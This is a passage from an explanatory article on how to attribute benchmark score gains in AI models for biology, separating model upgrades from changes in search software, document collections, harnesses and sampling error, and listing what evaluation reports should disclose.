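Better search software adds 14.2 points for either model, and replacing o3 with GPT-5 adds 6.6 points with either kind of software. The interaction is almost zero, so the split here doesn't depend on which upgrade is counted first. If a company upgraded both and credited its model with the full 21-point gain, about two-thirds of that gain would have come from the software. If someone had tested o3 with the better software and GPT-5 with the worse, GPT-5 would have scored 7.6 points lower than o3.

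Chen and colleagues also supplied all the supporting documents directly. GPT-4.1 then scored 93.5%, up from 14.6% with word matching and 35.4% with the better search. Human reviewers confirmed that the documents contained enough to answer the questions it still missed, so the remaining 6.5 points were reasoning errors. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, scored 10.4% with the better search and 83.3% with the documents supplied. Supplying the documents narrowed its gap with GPT-4.1 from 25 points to about 10, so much of the difference between the two models was in how well they searched.

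Changing the document collection alone also changes scores. Chen and colleagues added general web pages until the collection held 9.8 million documents. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with meaning-based search but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with word matching. The systems kept roughly the same ranking, but an evaluator who tested one model before the expansion and another after it could mistake the effect of the added documents for an improvement in the model.

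A fixed collection can be large. *CORE* (2026) tests search agents on BrowseComp-Plus, on 6.1 million Wikipedia articles saved on 1 November 2023, and on a web collection of 553 million documents. A biology evaluator could similarly save PubMed and the open-access literature on a chosen date. As the saved copy ages, newer models will have been trained on more of it, so the evaluator still needs closed-book scores to measure how well each model answers from memory.

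The rest of the harness has to stay fixed as well. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a programming test on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another. A shared harness may suit some models better than others, so it is probably fairest to run each model in both a shared harness and its developer's own, and to report both results.

### How much could be chance?

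A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone could have asked. If a model has probability p of answering such a question correctly, the standard error of its score on n independent questions is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

GPQA Diamond has 19 biology questions. For a model with a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/19), or about 10.5 percentage points. A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors either way, from about 49% to 91%, so a 15-point gain in biology could easily be luck.

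Comparing two models on the same questions gives a more precise result, because a hard question is hard for both. Let b be the number of questions the new model gets right and the old one wrong, and c the number that go the other way. Then

gain = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If 20 of 100 answers are newly right and 8 are newly wrong, the gain is 12 points and the standard error is √(28 − 1.44)/100, or about 5.2 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 2 to 22 points, so the gain is probably real but could be very small. If the scores were 60% and 72%, an evaluator who ignored the pairing would get a standard error of 6.6 points and an interval that includes zero.

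The interaction has its own sampling error. For each question, count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and calculate

d = (new with retrieval − new without) − (old with retrieval − old without).

The interaction is the average of d, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √n. In the invented example with 100 questions, d is −1 for the 8 questions that either change would fix and 0 for the rest, so the interaction is −8 points with a standard error of 2.7. With real models, the standard error would be larger because a change also makes them miss some questions they previously answered correctly. If the evaluator had used a different set of 100 questions in each condition, the standard error would have been about 9.4 points. An interaction of −8 points would then have been smaller than its standard error, and so very weak evidence.

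These formulas assume that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. Laurent and colleagues built the 400 DNA-sequence tasks in LABBench2 from 20 templates with 20 variants each. At 70% accuracy, 400 independent questions would give a standard error of 2.3 points. If a model always got either all or none of a template's variants right, the 400 tasks would be equivalent to only 20 independent questions, and the standard error would be 10.2 points. The actual standard error is probably somewhere in between, and an evaluator can estimate it by resampling whole templates instead of single questions.

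Models also give different answers when they try the same question again. Meta notes that its published intervals combine this variation with the uncertainty from having few questions. More attempts reduce only the variation between attempts. Radha and colleagues averaged three attempts per question, then drew 10,000 random samples from the question scores to estimate the uncertainty. Their two retrieval systems differed by 0.94 points for Gemma 4, with a 95% interval from −3.70 to +5.80, so the test doesn't show which system is better. They also found that GPT-5.4's 0.7-point gain from retrieval was not statistically significant.

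### What outsiders can infer about training

The four conditions show how much the model itself improved, but not what the developer did to improve it. Outsiders can't retrain a closed model with the expert biology texts removed from its training data, but they can look for the pattern of gains that each possible cause of the improvement should produce.

| Cause | Biology, closed-book | Unrelated subjects, closed-book | Biology with all facts supplied | What could mislead |
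|---|---|---|---|---|
| More curated biology in training | Rises, most for obscure facts | Little change | Little change | The same release may include training in reasoning |
| Better reasoning | Rises, most on questions with several steps | Rises | Rises | Practice on biology problems may help biology most |
| Better search | No change | No change | No change | A better model also chooses better search terms |
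| Leaked biology questions | Rises on the leaked test, less on new questions | Little change | May rise on the leaked test | The new questions may be harder |
| Changed test conditions | May rise | May rise | May rise | The old model may not support the new settings |

The simplest check is to subtract the gain in unrelated subjects from the gain in biology. If biology scores rise by 20 points and law and history scores rise by 5, the excess is 15 points, which suggests that something specific to biology changed. The control questions should start at a similar score, because a model that already gets 95% in history cannot gain 20 points. They should also require similar amounts of reasoning and recall.

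The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without certain biology texts show the reverse of the pattern in the first row, since they lost ability on closed-book biology questions and little else.

A model trained by Radha and colleagues shows how the check can fail. They trained a 49-billion-parameter general model further on 1.3 million scientific documents selected with fusion keywords, then fine-tuned it on about a million questions with worked reasoning, 83% of which covered mathematics and general science. The resulting model, Prospero, gained 10.7 points on the fusion test, but its GPQA score also improved by nearly 16% over the original model's. An outsider who saw both gains would credit better reasoning, and could be right, since the fine-tuning included so much worked mathematics. But nobody can tell without a version that skipped the fusion documents, which Radha and colleagues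 acknowledge they didn't train.

Prospero's gains were largest on qualitative fusion questions (18.4 points) and smallest on numerical calculations (4.4 points), which is closer to what we would expect from extra subject knowledge than from better reasoning. Format also affected scores. Partway through training, GPQA scores fell as the amount of fusion text increased, mostly because the model left more questions unanswered. They recovered once fine-tuning had fixed that.

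Differences in model size can also distort comparisons. On AssayBench, the gene-ranking test by De Brouwer and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.157 and C2S, a model specialised in single-cell biology, scored 0.036. This gap is weak evidence against specialised training because the version of C2S tested has only about 2 billion parameters. A general Qwen model of about the same size scored 0.028, slightly below C2S.

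### Practical limits

Developers often retire old models before anyone thinks of a comparison they want to make with them. An evaluator who saves complete answers, not just scores, can at least re-grade them later with a corrected answer key or a new grader. Including the same downloadable-weights model in every round also helps. Its weights never change, so if its score changes by more than chance would explain, the test conditions have changed.

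Some chat products search the web without being asked, which would spoil a closed-book test. Running the test through the developer's API with tools switched off is safer. The evaluator can also add a few questions about facts published that week, since a model that keeps answering them correctly almost certainly has access to search. If a commercial agent's logs are incomplete, it could find a leaked copy of the test without the evaluator noticing.

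Graders may favour the newer model, or the answer with citations, if they can see which is which. Removing names is easy, but retrieved answers often contain references that identify them, so those need to be removed too unless they are part of what the test measures. Radha and colleagues hid the models' identities from three AI judges and used the median score. When one judge gave full marks to an answer with a serious physics error, the other two gave it 40, so the median was 40. However, GPT-5.4 was both a judge and one of the models tested, and it may have given higher scores to reasoning like its own even with the identities hidden.

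A report that claims to explain a gain should disclose:

- the exact model versions, test dates, prompts, tools, reasoning effort and harness;
- what was in the searchable collection, when it was saved, how sources were selected and which software searched it;
- both models' scores in every condition, including any in which the new model did worse;
- results for each question, the number of attempts and the standard errors;
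- how the evaluator handled refusals, faulty answer keys and leaked pages;
- who wrote the questions, ran the test and marked the answers, and whether the graders knew which model they were marking.
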